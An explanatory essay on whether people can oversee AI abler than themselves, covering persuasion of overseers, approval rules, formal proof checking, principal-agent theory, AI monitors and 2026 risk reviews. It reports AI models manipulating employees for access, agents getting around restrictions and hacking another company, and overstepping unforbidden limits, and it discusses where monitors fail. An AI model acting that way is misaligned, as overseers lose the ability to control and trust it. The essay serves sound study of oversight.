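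Expertise seems to reduce AI's persuasive advantage a little. In the study with elite debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. None of these people were professional overseers, though, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on British and American participants. A safety engineer deciding whether to approve a model has more knowledge and more at stake than someone answering a survey, but may also depend on the model's own explanation of what it did.

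Second opinions look more promising. Wachowiak and colleagues found that private warnings from a second, weaker AI system cut a manipulative model's success rate by more than half. But relying on AI for such help may weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people who used a chatbot to judge news items over four weeks became worse at judging new items without it, though tiredness may explain part of the decline.

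How an organisation makes decisions may matter as much as how persuadable its staff are. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of persuading any one employee to give it access to something it shouldn't have. If any of ten employees can grant access alone, the model has about a 40 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If two particular employees both have to agree, and persuading one doesn't make it easier to persuade the other, its chance is 1 in 400. That condition isn't met if both have read the same misleading summary, so at least one of them needs to look at evidence that didn't come from the model. Requiring agreement also doesn't protect against an agent that finds a way around the restriction without persuading anyone, as some already have.

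## Can people oversee a machine that is abler than they are?

Requiring two people to agree helps only if at least one of them can tell good work from bad. A person may be able to do this even when the machine is abler, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. In *The Principles of Science* (1874), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but him would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. Finding them by hand could take weeks, but anyone can check them in a few minutes by multiplying.

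An overseer with a test like this doesn't have to understand how the machine found its answer or trust its motives, because a wrong answer fails the test however persuasive the machine's explanation is.

### A hard discovery with an easy check

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works in the same way. Checking it takes only arithmetic, whereas checking a proof means following every step of the argument, and even experts can miss a subtle error. According to Monash Lens, the conjecture dates from 1884, and many people claimed to have proved it, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but each of these proofs contained such an error.

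The map that Alpöge announced takes three numbers, x, y and z, and produces three new ones. The first is (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy). If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, this comes to −1/4. If x is 1, y is −3/2 and z is 13/2, then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the formula gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4. The other two new numbers are 0 in both cases. The map therefore sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

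The rest of the check is showing that the map stretches volume by the same factor everywhere. This means multiplying out an expression that could have contained terms of up to the 18th degree, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Everything cancels except the number −2. A computer can confirm in a moment the conditions that made the map so hard to find.

Checking was easy here because the answer was a single example. A proof that a conjecture is true has to cover every possible case, and no number of examples will do that.

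### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof covers every case with a chain of reasoning, and a computer can check the chain if someone writes it in a formal language. Each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules of logic. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each step. Trying every sequence at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years, but checking the right one takes only 20 steps.

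The program that does the checking can be small. Systems such as Lean and Isabelle include a lot of software for helping people and AI construct proofs, but every step must pass the checks of a small core program called the kernel. A mistake elsewhere in the software may make proofs harder to write, but it shouldn't cause the system to accept a false one. Experts can study the kernel closely, and other people can write separate checkers and compare the results.

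Proof-checking software has already verified a proof that human reviewers could not fully confirm. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees were only 99 per cent certain that the proof was right. Hales then led a project to write a formal version, which computers finished checking in 2014.

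People can check a formal proof without having to trust its author. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help with their proof about the Jacobian counterexample, but this is no reason to doubt the result, because Isabelle checks every step the same way whoever wrote it. Mathematicians can likewise accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading its 17 million lines. In this kind of work, people can already oversee a machine that does things far beyond their own abilities.

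### The right proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is what they meant. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names, along with a proof that the names always come out in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

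Ramos and colleagues took care to avoid gaps like this. The volume calculation uses nine formulas for how quickly the outputs change with the inputs, and Isabelle would have accepted the wrong formulas as long as the algebra was right. The researchers therefore also proved that the formulas describe the map's rates of change. They defined what it means for a map to have a polynomial inverse, proved that this map has none, and extended the result to every higher dimension. A reader still has to agree with their definitions, but reading a few definitions is much easier than finding the map.

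Proof checkers also can't check arguments that nobody has formalised. The error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts was a wrong sign, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. A checker would reject a wrong sign in the middle of a formal proof, but if the sign were wrong in the statement being proved, the checker could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Work without a proof checker

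Most of what people want from capable AI is harder to specify than a theorem. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will bear a given load, but not whether the town needs a bridge. An AI's plan to reform a pension system might take 40 years to play out, and people might still disagree about whether it had succeeded. People can often check parts of such a plan, like the arithmetic in its budget, but getting those parts right can make the plan look sounder than it is.

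A claim that a system is safe is especially hard to check because it resembles a conjecture about every case. One failure can refute it, but no number of successful tests can prove it. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its overseers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. For a system that does a million tasks a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

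Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people want, gives the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try out many messages and see which ones work. But if they want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error can't show whether their help was any good. Christiano fears that AI will make people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and that those goals will gradually displace the ones people really care about. For example, police forces might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security.

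### Hiring someone who knows more than you do

People have long had to rely on experts whose work they can't judge. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, such as a car owner, delegates a task to an agent, such as a mechanic. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trouble arises when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. A mechanic may recommend replacing a gearbox because it is faulty or just to earn more money, and the owner can't tell which.

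*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this theory to AI and defines "agency loss" as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. The agent may also earn an "agency rent", an extra benefit it gets because the principal can't see everything it knows and does.

Suppose a job succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the worker makes an effort and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, and the effort costs the worker the equivalent of £30. An employer who could see the effort would pay £30 for it. If the employer can see only the result, they have to offer a bonus of at least £100 for success, because effort raises the chance of earning it by only 30 percentage points. With a £100 bonus, a worker who makes the effort earns £90 on average, which includes an agency rent of £60.

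Now suppose a lazy worker succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so laziness shows up more clearly in the results. A £50 bonus is then enough, and the rent falls to £15. Better information can therefore save the employer a lot of money, even if the worker is no more honest.

### Do cleverer agents take more?

The worker in this example already calculates perfectly, so being cleverer wouldn't bring a larger rent. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents typically get only modest rents. According to Hanson, economists have found that supervision gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They haven't found that greater intelligence alone makes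 supervision harder.

Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to choose people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts the child would be worse off on average with more capable helpers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to explain why.

History has examples for both sides. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, took a large agency rent by amassing an enormous fortune. But when Mazarin died in 1661, Louis took charge of a powerful kingdom. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. Richard probably owed his success more to his rank and soldiers than to his intellect, which supports Hanson's view that cleverness isn't the main danger.

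But the usual economic models are a poor guide to cases like Edward's, because they assume that a court will enforce the agreement between principal and agent. They also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The employer in the example knows that the worker may be hard-working or lazy, but can't see which. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine uses a chemical reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which people hadn't forbidden because they hadn't thought of it.

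Economists have also rarely studied principals who reason less well than their agents, which is the relationship that matters here. And an agency rent measures only what an agent gains from a job, not what it does with the gains later. The research Hanson relies on was therefore mostly about a different situation, and its results often change when the assumptions do. This doesn't show that AI will exploit people. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them might even keep rents low.

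Hanson's claim also applies only if everything else stays equal, and it probably won't. If a machine's work is too advanced for people to follow, they know less about what it is doing, even if it isn't trying to hide anything, and hidden information is one of the difficulties Hanson lists. Greater ability could therefore make supervision harder indirectly.

Human employers get help from institutions that AI developers may have to replace. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare getting AI to do what people want with writing contracts, which never cover every possibility. A removal firm's contract doesn't need to tell the workers not to smash a vase in their way, because custom and the law fill the gap. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law about people who act on behalf of others. That law relies partly on penalties, but a fine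 can't deter a machine that owns nothing, so the penalties would have to fall on the people who build or use it.

### Powerful systems with narrow jobs

Another way to make supervision easier is to delegate less at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed using powerful AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of as a single agent that pursues broad goals. A translation system, one of his examples, might know a vast amount about the world and outperform every human translator, but its only job would be to turn one text into another. People could compare its work with that of rival systems.

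AI could still speed up its own development, because the services it provides could include designing new ones. Drexler argued that people can guide and monitor this research without taking part in every step, and that they should distinguish basic research from systems that act in the outside world. An AI adviser could set out several options with their costs, benefits and risks, without being designed to make people accept any of them.

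Drexler acknowledged that his approach would reduce the problem of controlling more independent AI without solving it. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and competition might favour advice that people like over advice that is good. Limited tasks can also add up to something that nobody has checked as a whole. And a developer may use one general-purpose model for many services, and the same flaw could then appear in all of them.

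In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that open systems that people can steer are as useful as a single autonomous agent and carry less risk. Whether they are as useful matters because many customers want an agent that will take on a whole project, and a company that offers only limited services may lose them to a competitor that offers such an agent.

### Asking AI to check AI

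Drexler suggested that AI services could also strengthen human oversight by criticising and monitoring other AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

AI critics could help people oversee abler machines because people can often check a criticism as easily as a counterexample. A programmer might never find the flaw in a million lines of code, but could confirm it in minutes if an AI critic supplied an input that made the program crash. Such help would be particularly useful because human evaluators tend to approve wrong answers that look right.

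A critic that finds nothing is much less informative, since the work may be sound or the critic may have missed something. A second critic helps only if it misses different errors. Two critics that each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 60 per cent if they miss exactly the same ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out that the principal-agent problem can also arise between two AI systems, so someone who uses AI to supervise AI has to worry about whether the supervisor is doing its job.

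### Why the risk was low in 2026

So far, people have been safe partly because AI isn't able enough to do much harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (aims or behaviour that conflict with what people intended). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that the safeguards or the training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methodology would have revealed a higher risk.

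The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but did neither. They changed some wording in response to the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

If AI is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it becomes less safe as it improves. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may have helped to find mistakes but is hardly an independent opinion.

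Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. In July, AI agents at OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

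### When research outruns review

Even a reliable check is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose a company's reviewers can examine everything its AI researchers produce today. If the amount of research doubles every six months and the reviewers' capacity doubles every two years, then in two years they can examine only an eighth of the research.

Companies' AI models already produce far more than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' work for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work. Anthropic couldn't realistically have done this search without AI, but its staff couldn't have checked more than a small sample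 of Claude's verdicts.

The problem is less serious in fields with proof checkers, because computers can check formal proofs and people have to read only the statements and definitions. Even so, the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day would keep mathematicians busy. In fields without proof checkers, reviewers who fall behind can examine a sample, rely more on AI or ask the researchers to wait.

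Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare, disastrous ones. Reviewers who examine one design in eight have a seven-in-eight chance of missing a flaw that occurs in only one design. Drexler's distinction suggests a better rule, which is to let basic research run quickly and review anything about to act in the outside world. But this rule is hard to apply to AI research because companies use their new models internally to write code and run experiments, so a flaw in one model could affect the next before any reviewer noticed it.

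Waiting would give reviewers time to catch up, and companies do sometimes slow down. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, after the Hugging Face incident surprised it. Anthropic, however, has dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has also called for slower progress in AI capabilities, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

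Some people who have worked on safety at these companies doubt that review will keep up. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that if companies build superintelligence, progress may go "from merely fast to uncontrollable". He blames competition, saying companies spend too little on safety because they can't risk falling behind.

Faster research would make this worse because each review would hold up more progress. Today, a three-month review holds up at most three months of a company's progress. If research became ten times faster, the same review could hold up as much progress as the company now makes in two and a half years. Companies would therefore have more reason to cut reviews short, even though there would be more to review.
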